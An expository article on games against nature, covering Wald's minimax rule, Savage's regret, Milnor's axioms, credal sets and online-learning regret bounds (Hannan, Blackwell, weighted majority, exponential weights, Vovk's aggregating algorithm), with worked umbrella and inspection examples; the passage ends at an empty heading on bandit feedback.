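# Learning Against an Adversarial Nature: Regret Minimization, Game-Theoretic Probability and Infra-Bayesian Bounds

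## Games against nature: Wald's minimax rule and Savage's regret

A game against nature is a decision problem written as a two-player game. One player is a person who must act, such as an inspector deciding whether to accept a shipment. The other player, nature, stands for whatever determines the facts that affect the result. The person picks an action, nature picks a state of the world, and a table gives the score. This does not imply that nature has aims. Framing the problem this way lets the person work out what an action guarantees without probabilities for its possible results.

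Abraham Wald (1902–1950), a Hungarian-born mathematician at Columbia University, rebuilt statistics on this picture. He outlined a general theory of decisions in 1939. *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald, 1945) connected it with the theory of games that the mathematician John von Neumann had founded in 1928. His book *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) presents the mature version of the theory.

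Three later theories also treat nature as an opponent. Online learning, a branch of computer science, compares a learner's running score with the scores of a panel of experts. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic probability replaces the probabilities of textbook theory with bets. Infra-Bayesian theory, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses hypotheses that each specify only a set of probability distributions and let nature choose freely within it. All three drop Wald's assumption that the data come from a true probability distribution on the statistician's list.

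### Wald's decision problem

Wald's book starts from a sequence of observations with a distribution F. The statistician does not know F, but she knows a class of distributions, Ω, that contains it. Ω is given as part of the problem, and might consist of every normal distribution, or every distribution that makes the observations independent of one another. Learning theorists now use the word realizability for the assumption that the learner's class contains the true distribution.

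She then chooses a decision function, a complete plan that specifies, after any run of observations, whether to stop or go on, what to observe next, and which final decision to take once she stops. A loss function assigns a loss to each final decision under each possible F. The risk of a plan δ under F, written r(F, δ), is the expected loss plus the expected cost of the observations. Both expectations are averages under F, so the theory assumes that F exists as a fact about the world, though one hidden from her.

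Wald calls one plan uniformly better than another if its risk is no greater under every F in Ω and smaller under at least one, and he calls a plan admissible if no plan is uniformly better than it. Most pairs of plans cannot be ranked this way, because each has lower risk under some distributions. A statistician with a prior, meaning a probability distribution over Ω, can choose the plan with the lowest average risk (a Bayes solution). Wald thought that in many problems nobody is entitled to assume a prior, and that where one exists the experimenter usually does not know it. For those cases he offered the minimax solution, the plan whose largest risk over Ω is as small as possible.

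In one of Wald's examples, an inspector must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods. To make the problem small enough to solve by hand, suppose that either 10% or 40% of the units in a large lot are defective. The correct decision is to accept at 10% and reject at 40%. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision. The inspector may examine one unit without adding to the loss.

| Plan | Risk at 10% defective | Risk at 40% defective | Worst risk |
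|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always reject | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go by the unit: accept if sound, reject if defective | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reject if defective; if sound, reject with probability 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last plan is a mixed strategy, meaning that a chance device chooses among fixed plans. Here the player rejects outright a third of the time and otherwise decides based on the unit. It has the smallest maximum risk of any plan, but showing this requires a second calculation.

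### The minimax theorem and the least favourable prior

Nature can also use a mixed strategy, choosing the lot at random, and a probability over lots is mathematically the same as a prior. If the 40% lot has probability 0.6, always rejecting has an average risk of 0.4, and so does going by the unit, since 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4. Always accepting has an average risk of 0.6, as does accepting only when the unit is defective. No plan has an average risk below 0.4 against this prior, and the inspector's mixed plan never has a risk above 0.4, so neither side can improve by changing its strategy.

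Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games with finitely many pure strategies on each side, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In every such game, the highest expected gain that one player can guarantee by mixing strategies equals the lowest expected loss that the other can guarantee by mixing, so it doesn't matter who has to announce a mixed strategy first.

For a finite Ω, the proof starts by plotting each plan as a point whose coordinates are its risks under F₁, F₂ and so on. Because the statistician may mix plans, these points fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let v be the smallest worst risk that any plan attains. No plan has all its risks below v, so the region does not meet the set of points whose coordinates are all below v. That set is also convex, and a flat surface can always be placed between two convex sets that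 do not meet. The surface's equation assigns a weight to each coordinate, and no weight can be negative, because the set below v extends downward without limit in every coordinate. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights form a prior under which every plan has an average risk of at least v. The minimax plan's risk is never above v, so its average is exactly v and it is a Bayes solution for that prior.

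Wald calls such a prior least favourable: the lowest average risk that the statistician can achieve against it is at least as high as against any other prior. In the inspector's case it puts 0.6 on the bad lot. Once she has drawn a sound unit, the two lots are equally probable (0.6 × 0.6 against 0.4 × 0.9), so she loses nothing by randomizing, and rejecting with probability one third makes her two risks equal. A minimax statistician therefore behaves like a Bayesian who holds the least favourable prior. Wald also proved that under general conditions the Bayes solutions and their limiting cases form a complete class, which means that for any plan outside the class some plan inside it is uniformly better.

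Extending this theory from finite games to statistics was difficult because Ω is usually infinite. Wald's 1949 paper, also titled *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that minimax solutions exist under weaker conditions than his earlier results, which required Ω to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded). Even the normal distributions with variance 1 and an arbitrary mean don't meet that requirement.

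Wald saw that the analogy is imperfect. The experimenter wants a low risk, but "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" it. He thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if nature did. He also argued that the mathematics of games yields the results on admissible plans and complete classes even if one rejects this pessimism. This second defence seems stronger. The pessimism has odd consequences, which a table with two rows can show.

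### The umbrella: maximin and regret

A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Each outcome has a reward between 0 and 1, equal to one minus the loss. Carrying the umbrella earns 0.5 in any weather. Leaving it at home earns 1 on a dry day and 0 in the rain.

| | Reward if dry | Reward if rain | Regret if dry | Regret if rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leave | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
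| Toss a fair coin | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Minimizing the worst loss is the same as maximizing the worst reward, so the rule is called maximin when stated in terms of rewards. If the walker carries the umbrella with probability q, her expected reward is 1 − q/2 on a dry day and q/2 on a wet one. The wet-day reward is never the larger, so her expected reward is at least q/2 whatever the weather, and this bound is largest at q = 1. Under maximin, she always carries the umbrella. The maximin value, the largest expected reward she can guarantee, is 0.5.

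In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimizing a different quantity, the reward of the best action for the actual state of the world minus the reward of the action taken. The right half of the table shows these differences. Most later writers call this quantity regret. Savage found the word too emotional, since the person may never learn what she missed. The minimax regret rule picks the action, or the mixture of actions, whose largest regret is smallest. Carrying with probability q gives a regret of q/2 if the day is dry and (1 − q)/2 if it rains. These are equal at q = 1/2, so the walker tosses a fair coin, and her worst regret is 0.25.

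Without randomization, her worst regret would be 0.5 whether she carried or left, but 0 if nature had to announce the weather first. When both sides can randomize, her expected regret under optimal play is 0.25 regardless of who commits to a strategy first, as the minimax theorem guarantees. Nature's least favourable prior is an even chance of rain.

Savage treated the same problem as an even-money bet in which one can win 1, lose 1, or decline and get 0. Rescaling these payoffs to run from 0 to 1 gives the umbrella table. Maximin rules out every such bet, however good the odds, because losing is possible. This dispute often doesn't arise in Wald's own statistical problems. If every distribution in Ω has some correct decision with zero loss, as in the inspector's case, the best achievable loss in each state is 0, so loss equals regret, ignoring observation costs. Loss and regret differ when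 some states are bad whatever one does, as rain is for the walker.

One argument for regret concerns the value of information. Under maximin, the walker would pay nothing for a perfect barometer, because she is already guaranteed 0.5 without it, and with it she still gets only 0.5 when it rains. Once she owns the barometer, admissibility does favour using it, since leaving the umbrella at home on days she knows will be dry is uniformly better than always carrying it. Under minimax regret, with the perfectly informed walker as the standard, the barometer cuts her worst regret from 0.25 to 0.

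Minimax regret also has a defect, because adding an option the walker never uses can change how she chooses between the others. Suppose she could also wear a heavy raincoat that earns 0.8 in the rain and 0 on a dry day. The best reward in the rain is now 0.8, so the regret there is 0.3 for carrying the umbrella and 0.8 for leaving it. To minimize her worst regret, she now carries the umbrella 80% of the time, up from 50%, and leaves it 20% of the time, which gives a worst regret of 0.4.

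### What Milnor's axioms settle

The mathematician John Milnor turned complaints of this sort into a theorem. He studied criteria for these games through axioms in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), though later writers usually cite the chapter he published under the same title (Milnor 1954). The economist Leonid Hurwicz had by then characterized a criterion that weighs the best result of each action against its worst, using axioms from a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020).

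Three of Milnor's requirements carry most of the weight.

- Adding a new action should not change the ranking of the old ones. Minimax regret breaks this, as the raincoat demonstrates.
- Adding the same bonus to every action in one state should not change the ranking. Maximin breaks this. Pay the walker an extra 0.5 whenever it rains, umbrella or no umbrella, and carrying now earns 0.5 or 1 while leaving earns 1 or 0.5. Maximin then tells her to toss a coin, although the bonus has nothing to do with what she does.
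- Splitting a state into two identical copies should not change the ranking. The old rule of treating all states as equally probable breaks this. With "dry" and "rain" it rates the two actions equal, at 0.5 each; with "dry", "rain before noon" and "rain after noon" it gives leaving only a third and prefers to carry.

Hardly anyone disputes that a criterion should rank all actions, ignore how actions and states are labeled, and prefer an action that does better in every state. The only criterion that does this and also meets the requirements about new actions and bonuses is the equal-probability rule, whose ranking can change when someone splits a state. No criterion therefore meets every requirement. The theorem does not settle the choice between Wald and Savage, but it shows exactly which requirement each rule violates. Someone who thinks unused options are irrelevant has a reason to reject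 regret, and someone who thinks unavoidable misfortune is irrelevant has a reason to reject maximin.

*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a person who receives signals about an unknown yes-or-no fact from a source of unknown quality, much like a barometer that is right with some probability between one half and one. Nature picks the quality. The person must report a degree of belief, and her regret measures how far it is from the belief that an observer who knew the quality would hold. The paper uses regret rather than maximin because, much as in the barometer argument, nature would make the source worthless under maximin and the person would ignore it.

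With one signal, nature tosses a fair coin between a perfect source and a useless one, and the person answers a positive signal with a belief of 3/4. Her squared error is 1/16 in either case. Che and colleagues find that with three or more signals the informative source is no longer perfect, and in large samples its accuracy approaches one half at the rate 1/√n, where n is the number of signals. The person's worst-case regret therefore stays above zero however many signals she gets. Yet if the source is fixed and even slightly informative, she does eventually learn the fact. Her error shrinks like e^(−C√n) for some constant C, more slowly than that of an observer who knows the source's quality. The two results are consistent because the worst case lets nature pick a different source for each sample size, while the second result holds the source fixed as the sample grows. In both, as in Wald,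 the signals come from a true process that belongs to a set the person knows.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

In the umbrella table nature could pick any weather, and in the inspector's problem it could pick either of two lots. A credal set, which is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions over the outcomes, can describe total ignorance, a single distribution, or the many cases in between. The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over the distributions in the credal set.

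Suppose a forecaster says only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. The credal set consists of all the distributions in that range. Leaving the umbrella has an expected reward of one minus the chance of rain, so its lower expectation is 0.4, while carrying it has a lower expectation of 0.5. Maximin now means choosing the action with the highest lower expectation, so the walker carries the umbrella. If the forecaster had said "between 0.2 and 0.4", leaving it would have a lower expectation of 0.6, and the walker would go without. The pure worst case and the ordinary probabilistic case are the two extremes of this rule, since the lower expectation is the smallest entry in the row when the credal set holds every distribution and an ordinary expectation when it holds only one.

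Unlike ordinary expectations, lower expectations are not additive, and this property recurs throughout the later theories. Take the range from 0.2 to 0.6 again, and consider a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Its lower expectation is 0.2. Leaving the umbrella, which pays 1 if it stays dry, has a lower expectation of 0.4. But a walker who leaves the umbrella and holds the ticket receives exactly 1 in any weather, so the lower expectation of the combination is 1, which is more than 0.2 + 0.4. The distribution that is worst for one gamble is best for the other, so no single distribution is worst for both. In general, the lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations.

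In a single play, requiring the set to be convex does not change the lower expectations. An expected value varies linearly between two distributions, so its minimum always occurs at an endpoint. The two distributions that give rain a probability of 0.2 and 0.6 therefore have the same lower expectations as the whole interval between them. With many plays, convexity can matter, because the result then depends on how often nature may choose.

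### How much freedom nature has

Suppose she takes the walk every day and sees the weather each evening, whether or not she carried the umbrella. The same interval, 0.2 to 0.6, can describe quite different worlds.

**One fixed distribution.** Nature chooses a chance of rain once, from the known set, and every day is an independent draw from it. This is the standard case in Wald's theory. If the chance is 0.3, the observed frequency of rain after 400 days will be within 0.05 of it about 95% of the time. Because the chance stays fixed, the walker can learn from this record that it is below one half, leave the umbrella at home and earn 0.7 a day on average instead of 0.5.

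**Any distribution in a set.** Each morning nature chooses a new chance of rain from the credal set, possibly depending on everything that has happened so far. The long-run frequency of rain must still end up between 0.2 and 0.6, but it need not converge. Suppose the chance stays at 0.2 for 400 days and then rises permanently to 0.6. A walker who trusts the overall frequency leaves the umbrella at home for about another 1,200 days, and on each of them she expects 0.1 less than she would get by carrying it. Over that time she loses the 120 points she had gained over carrying in the drier period. The only payoff the credal set guarantees despite such changes is the 0.5 a day from carrying. Infra-Bayesian theory allows nature this freedom and measures a learner by her maximin regret, the total by which she falls short of the maximin value of a true hypothesis.

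Nature can choose any sequence of wet and dry days, and no probability governs the choice. It may rain on exactly the days when a predictable walker has left the umbrella at home. Online learning and game-theoretic probability both work under these conditions. The only randomness in the problem comes from the learner, when she randomizes her own choices.

Wald's framework can cover arbitrary sequences if Ω contains every distribution over endless sequences of weather, including those that put all their probability on a single sequence. The true distribution is then certain to be in Ω, but the assumption rules nothing out, so the minimax rule gives no useful advice. Since it might rain every day, the walker can guarantee only 0.5 a day, the same as before she had seen any weather. Savage's regret is no more useful over many days if the standard is the best action on each separate day, because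 nobody can match a rival who knows every day's weather in advance. Online learning gets useful guarantees for arbitrary sequences by using a weaker standard, hindsight regret, which compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single expert or action over the whole run.

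## Regret in repeated play and prediction with expert advice

The practice of judging a decision maker against the best single rule goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins, who described the compound decision problem in 1951. In this problem, a statistician faces n decisions of the same form, may use the data from all of them in making each one, and wants a low average risk. In Robbins's example, each of n unknown states is either −1 or +1. The statistician sees one measurement of each state, with added normal noise of mean 0 and variance 1, and must guess the state.

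Taken alone, each guess is one of Wald's problems. The minimax rule guesses +1 when the measurement is positive and −1 otherwise, and it errs with probability 0.159 whichever state is true. Robbins saw that she can often do better on average by using all n measurements together. When n is large, their mean is close to 2f − 1, where f is the fraction of states that equal +1, so she can estimate f. She can then treat this estimate as the prior probability of +1, and guess +1 whenever the measurement exceeds ½ ln((1 − f)/f). If f is 0.9, the cut-off moves from 0 to −1.10, and her average error rate falls from 15.9% to 7.0%.

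The states need not come from a probability distribution. Nature may choose any list of −1s and +1s, and the noise is independent across measurements. The fraction f is a property of the finished list, but it plays the role of the prior that Wald thought experimenters usually lack. In *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions* (1955), Hannan and Robbins compare Robbins's procedure with "simple" rules, which treat every measurement in the same way. For large n, the procedure's risk is close to that of the best simple rule chosen with knowledge of f, uniformly over the lists nature might choose.

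### Hannan's repeated game and hindsight regret

James Hannan, Robbins's student, wanted a similar result for decisions made one after another. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he recalls Robbins responding that someone with all the data can estimate the proportions of the states, but someone who has seen only the earlier cases has a harder problem. Hannan published a solution in 1957, stated as a repeated game. The player faces the same table of losses in every round, her opponent can make any sequence of moves, and she sees each move only after she has acted. *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game* (Chen, 1997) describes her benchmark as the risk of the best simple strategy for someone who knows how often the opponent made each move.

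Write a₁, …, a_T for the learner's actions over T rounds, y₁, …, y_T for nature's moves, and ℓ(a, y) for the loss. The learner's hindsight regret is

R_T = [ℓ(a₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(a_T, y_T)] − min over a of [ℓ(a, y₁) + … + ℓ(a, y_T)].

The second bracket uses the same action a in all T rounds. Summing Savage's regret over those rounds would instead allow a different a in each round, so the minimum would be inside the sum. The two regrets are equal when T is 1. For larger T, Savage's total is at least as large, and usually much larger.

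The walker with the umbrella shows how hindsight regret differs from Savage regret. Suppose six of ten days are dry and four are wet. Carrying the umbrella every day earns 5, leaving it every day earns 6, and choosing correctly each morning would earn 8. A walker who earned 5.5 has a hindsight regret of 0.5 (6 − 5.5) and a Savage regret of 2.5 (8 − 5.5). If she had guessed well and earned 7, she would have beaten both fixed actions and her hindsight regret would be −1, whereas Savage regret cannot be negative.

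Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) motivates the definition of regret with a guessing game. An opponent picks numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner's loss on each guess is its squared error. If the numbers were independent draws from one distribution, the best policy would be to guess the mean every time, and the expected loss per round would be the variance. A natural measure of a learner would then be her expected loss minus that of the best fixed guess. Hindsight regret makes the same comparison without assuming a distribution. Orabona concedes that a fixed guess is a less obvious competitor when the sequence is arbitrary, but a learner can nearly match its average loss over many rounds.

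Learning theorists say a learner has no regret if R_T/T is at most zero in the limit for every sequence. Game theorists call this property Hannan consistency. According to Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, that term may date only from 2001, since few people knew the details of Hannan's paper before computer scientists rediscovered the problem in the 1990s.

### Why the learner must randomize

In Orabona's guessing game, the learner can guess the average of the numbers so far. Her regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, or about 32 after 1,000 rounds, even if the opponent sees each guess before choosing. The average moves by at most about 1/t in round t, so her guess is close to the average that includes the new number.

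The same policy fails when the learner must predict a bit, 0 or 1, and loses 1 for each error. Suppose she always predicts the bit that has come up more often, and predicts 0 when the counts are equal. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … she errs in every round. Every other deterministic rule fails on some sequence too, because nature can work out each prediction from the past and produce the other bit, so she errs T times in T rounds. Now consider two constant experts, one who always predicts 0 and one who always predicts 1. Exactly one of them errs in each round, so their errors add up to T and the better expert errs at most T/2 times. Every deterministic predictor therefore has a regret of at least T/2 on some sequence.

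For this reason, *Conditional Universal Consistency* notes that every rule with Hannan's property must randomize at least sometimes. Randomizing helps only if nature must choose the bit before the learner's prediction is drawn, though nature may know the probabilities. The probabilities must also depend on the past record, because a fair coin errs about half the time on a sequence of all 1s, where one expert never errs.

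Hannan's strategy plays the best reply to a smoothed version of the opponent's record. A simple variant for predicting bits shows why this works. Before each prediction, the learner takes the counts of past 0s and 1s, adds a random number between 0 and √T to each, and predicts the bit with the larger total. Nature can raise a count by only 1 in a round, which changes the prediction with probability at most 1/√T. Over T rounds, the learner therefore makes on average at most √T more errors than if the counts had already included each new bit when she predicted it.

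By a lemma that Orabona credits to Hannan, if the better-informed player always plays the action that is best up to and including the current round, her total loss is no greater than that of the best fixed action. The proof is by induction. The action she plays in round T is the best fixed action for the whole run. Over the first T − 1 rounds, she did at least as well as the action that was best for those rounds, and therefore at least as well as the action she plays in round T. The random numbers distort the counts by at most √T, so the learner's expected regret is at most 2√T. Hannan's own bounds have the same dependence on time. For finite games, Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems* gives the regret per round as of order 1/√n after n rounds, uniformly over the opponent's moves.

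### Blackwell's approachability theorem

David Blackwell reached the same result geometrically. Von Neumann's theorem covers games where each round yields a number. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), Blackwell studied games where each round yields a vector, or list of numbers. A player generally can't maximize a vector, but she can try to steer its average over the rounds into a target set S. Blackwell called S approachable if she has a strategy that brings the average as close to S as she likes, whatever her opponent does.

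By Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *Approachability in Two-Player Games*, a closed convex set is approachable if and only if every half-space that contains it is forceable. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat surface. The player can force it if she has a mixed action whose expected payoff lies in it for every move of the opponent. By von Neumann's theorem, there is an equivalent condition that is often easier to check. For each mixed action that the opponent might announce in advance, the player must have a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set.

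The strategy follows from the condition. Whenever the average payoff lies outside S, the player finds the nearest point of S and takes the hyperplane through it perpendicular to the line joining it to the average. The player then chooses the action that keeps the next expected payoff on the far side of this hyperplane, whatever the opponent does. This pulls the average towards S, and the distance between them shrinks like 1/√T.

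To get a no-regret learner, let the payoff in each round be a vector with one entry for each fixed action, equal to the learner's loss minus that action's loss. The target is the set of vectors with no positive entry. If the learner knew nature's mixed action, she could play the best action against it, and no entry would be positive on average. The approachability condition therefore holds, and she can approach the target. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) proves Hannan's result this way. According to *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013), Blackwell himself used a different vector. He paired the average payoff with the observed frequencies of nature's moves and aimed for the pairs in which the payoff is at least the best possible against those frequencies. Hannan told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi that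 he had not seen that approachability applied to his problem until Blackwell pointed it out.

When the strategy is applied to the vector of regrets, the learner plays each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, and ignores actions whose regret is negative. (If none is positive, she may play anything.) If each positive regret is multiplied by the same action's expected regret in the new round, the products add up to zero. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the vector of positive regrets then grows by at most N per round if there are N actions and the losses lie between 0 and 1. After T rounds, the vector's length is at most √(TN), and so is her largest regret. With 10 actions and 1,000 rounds, that bound is 100. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, this growth with √N is worse than the √(ln N) of exponential weights, a method that grew out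 of computer science.

### Experts and weighted majority

Prediction with expert advice replaces the learner's own actions with a panel. The experts may be weather models, human forecasters or fixed actions, and nobody assumes that any of them is good. There are N experts and T rounds. In each round:

1. The learner divides a total weight of 1 among the experts.
2. Nature sets a loss between 0 and 1 for each expert.
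3. The learner pays the weighted average of these losses, and sees them all.

If the learner must follow one expert at a time, she draws one at random with probabilities equal to the weights, and her expected loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. Her regret is her total loss minus that of the best expert.

Suppose first that the experts predict bits and that one of them is perfect, though the learner does not know which. This is the simplest form of the realizability assumption. She can predict with the majority of the remaining experts and drop every expert who errs. Whenever she errs, at least half of the remaining experts err too, so with ten experts she makes at most three errors, however long the run.

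If no expert is perfect, dismissal is too harsh, because the panel may soon be empty. The weighted majority algorithm, which the computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in full in 1994, halves an expert's weight instead. All weights start at 1, and the learner predicts the bit with more weight behind it. When she errs, at least half the total weight was on the wrong bit, and this part is halved, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After M errors it is at most N(3/4)^M. The best expert, with m errors, still has weight (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Hence

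M ≤ (m ln 2 + ln N)/ln(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log₂ N).

If the best of ten experts makes 100 mistakes, the learner makes at most 249. Penalizing mistaken experts less heavily brings the factor of 2.41 down towards 2. No deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2, because nature can make the learner err in every round, while one of two experts who always make opposite predictions errs in at most half the rounds.

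### Exponential weights and the proof of the bound

Randomizing lowers the factor to 1, with a small extra term. In the exponential weights algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire call Hedge, the learner gives expert i a weight proportional to e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the expert's total loss so far. The learning rate η > 0 determines how sharply she reacts to losses.

The proof follows the total weight, which serves as a potential function, a single number that summarizes the state of the game. Let W_t be the sum of e^(−ηLᵢ) over all experts after round t, so that W₀ = N. The ratio W_t/W_{t−1} is the weighted average of e^(−η × loss) over the experts, with the learner's own weights for that round. Let h_t be her loss, the weighted average of the losses themselves. Then

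ln(W_t/W_{t−1}) ≤ −ηh_t + η²/8.

This inequality is Hoeffding's lemma. With the round's weights and losses held fixed, the left side is a function of η whose value at η = 0 is 0 and whose slope there is −h_t. Its second derivative is the variance of the losses under some set of weights, which is at most 1/4 because the losses lie between 0 and 1. Integrating twice gives the term η²/8.

Now add the inequalities for all T rounds. With H for the learner's total loss, this gives ln W_T − ln N ≤ −ηH + η²T/8. If L* is the total loss of the best expert, W_T is at least e^(−ηL*), because the weight of that expert is part of the sum. Putting the two together and dividing by η,

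H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η raises the first term because the learner is slow to find the best expert, and a large η raises the second because she overreacts to single rounds. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2).

With N = 10 and T = 1,000, the learning rate is 0.136, so a loss of 1 multiplies an expert's weight by 0.873. Each of the two terms in the bound is about 17, so on any sequence the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most 34, or about 0.034 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the per-round bound falls to 0.011. Increasing the number of experts from ten to a million would raise the bound for 1,000 rounds only from 34 to 83.

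The bound holds even if Nature chooses each round's losses after seeing the weights, because the proof uses only the losses that occurred. However, the bound of 34 applies to expected loss, and a learner who draws one expert per round may do worse by chance. *Relax and Localize* (Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan, 2012) gives a margin for this chance variation. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the learner's actual total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most about 77 with probability 95%.

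Rakhlin and colleagues also explain where the potential comes from, which they say had been a mystery. In principle, the learner could compute in every round the worst regret that nature can still inflict if both sides play perfectly from then on, and choose her weights to keep it low. This is Wald's minimax rule applied to the whole run, but the computation is usually infeasible. She can instead use an upper bound on that quantity, provided that she can always choose weights that keep the bound from rising, whatever nature does next. One such bound is the logarithm of the total weight, divided by η, plus an allowance for the rounds still to come. Their version of the algorithm chooses a new learning rate in each round and guarantees regret of at most 2√(2T ln N) for losses between −1 and 1, twice the bound that the proof above gives for that range.

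The best learning rate depends on T, the number of rounds. A learner who does not know T can set the rate for one round, then restart with the rate for two rounds, four, eight and so on, which multiplies the regret bound by at most 3.42. If she knows that the best expert's loss, L*, will be small, she can use a higher rate and keep her regret to at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N, where N is the number of experts. With ten experts and an L* of 50, this is under 18.

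These guarantees are relative to the panel of experts. If the best of ten experts errs in 450 of 1,000 rounds, the bound guarantees the learner at most 484 expected errors, which is close to the 500 expected from tossing a coin. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) notes that predictions with low regret are "only as good as the baseline they are compared to", and nobody can guarantee in advance that the baseline will fit the data.

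### A lower bound from coin flips

No algorithm can improve much on √(T ln N / 2) for losses of this kind. Suppose nature tosses a separate fair coin for each expert in each round, with a loss of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The learner's expected total loss is then T/2 however she sets her weights. Each expert's total also has mean T/2, with a standard deviation of √T/2. For large N, the smallest of the N totals is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean. The learner's expected regret is therefore about √(2 ln N) × √T/2 = √(T ln N / 2), which matches the upper bound.

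The average regret over coin tosses cannot exceed the worst case, so for every learner some fixed sequence of losses produces at least this much regret. The lower and upper bounds match exactly only in the limit of many experts and many rounds. With ten experts, the smallest total loss is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, or about 24 after 1,000 rounds. The best possible guarantee for that case therefore lies between about 24 and 34. For a learner who predicts bits, Thomas Cover worked out in the 1960s exactly which guarantees are possible, a result related to the correspondence between regret bounds and betting.

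### Vovk's aggregating algorithm

In the guessing game with squared error, the learner's regret grows only like ln T, and with a finite panel of experts it can stay bounded as T grows. Vovk explained the difference in 1990 with his aggregating algorithm, which uses the same exponential weights but combines the experts' predictions differently.

The mix loss of round t is −(1/η) ln(W_t/W_{t−1}). Summed over all rounds, the mix losses equal −(1/η) ln(W_T/N), which is at most L* + (ln N)/η. The term ηT/8 came from the gap between the mix loss and the learner's actual loss, which was the weighted average of the experts' losses. If the learner can always find a prediction whose loss is at most the mix loss, whatever the outcome, that term disappears and her regret is at most (ln N)/η for any number of rounds. Vovk called a loss function mixable if, for some η, such a prediction exists for every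 set of weights and every set of expert predictions.

Squared error for an outcome of 0 or 1 is mixable with η = 2. If two experts with equal weights predict 0 and 1, the mix loss is 0.283 for either outcome, while a learner who predicts ½ has a loss of only 0.25. With ten experts, a learner can keep total regret to at most (ln 10)/2, or about 1.15.

Absolute error is not mixable. With the same two experts, any prediction between 0 and 1 has a loss of at least ½ on one of the outcomes, while the mix loss is below ½ for every positive η. Absolute error is also the probability of a mistake for a learner who predicts bits at random, saying 1 with probability 0.7 when her prediction is 0.7. The coin-flip argument therefore applies, and regret of order √T is unavoidable. Whether regret grows depends on the curvature of the loss function, which lets a learner gain by averaging the experts instead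 of picking one.

### Log loss and the Bayes mixture

In the simplest case, a forecaster announces a probability for every possible outcome, and her loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. This log loss can exceed 1, so the bounds for losses between 0 and 1 do not apply to it, but it is mixable with η = 1.

An expert's total log loss L is the negative logarithm of the product of the probabilities the expert gave to the actual outcomes. With η = 1, the expert's weight e^(−L) is that product, which statisticians call the likelihood. The normalized weights are therefore the posterior probabilities of a Bayesian who started with equal belief in each expert. The aggregating algorithm forecasts with the Bayes mixture, the average of the experts' forecasts weighted by those posterior probabilities, and its log loss equals the mix loss.

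Suppose expert A forecasts an 80% chance of rain every day, expert B forecasts 30%, and the weather over four days is rain, dry, rain, rain.

| Day | Weather | Weight on A beforehand | Mixture's chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Dry | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Rain | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Rain | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Expert A gave this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.102, and B gave it 0.019. The mixture's probabilities for the actual weather multiply to 0.061, the average of the two. The mixture's log loss is 2.80 and A's is 2.28, so the regret is 0.52.

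The mixture assigns any sequence the average of the N experts' probabilities, which is at least 1/N times the largest. Taking negative logarithms shows that the mixture's loss is at most L* + ln N, where L* is the best expert's loss. With ten experts, the mixture's loss exceeds the best expert's by at most about 2.30, after any number of rounds. If the forecaster starts with unequal beliefs, her regret against an expert with prior probability π is at most ln(1/π).

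No forecaster can guarantee regret below ln N under log loss in general. Suppose each of the N experts is certain of a different sequence. The forecaster must give at least one of these sequences a probability of 1/N or less. If nature produces that sequence, her loss is at least ln N, while the expert who predicted it has zero loss.

The argument doesn't assume that any of the experts is right about how the weather comes about, or even that the weather has a distribution. Bayes's rule is usually justified as a way to learn which hypothesis is true, but the guarantee here is for using it to combine forecasts, with the posterior probabilities serving only as weights.

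The guarantee covers the forecasts but does not automatically extend to decisions based on them. Suppose one expert forecasts a 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the Bayesian predicts whichever bit her mixture makes more probable. She is again a deterministic predictor, so an alternating sequence can make her err in every round, even though each expert's favoured bit comes up half the time. Her log loss stays within ln 2 of the better expert's throughout, because both experts forecast poorly on such a sequence.

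### Bandit feedback and Exp3

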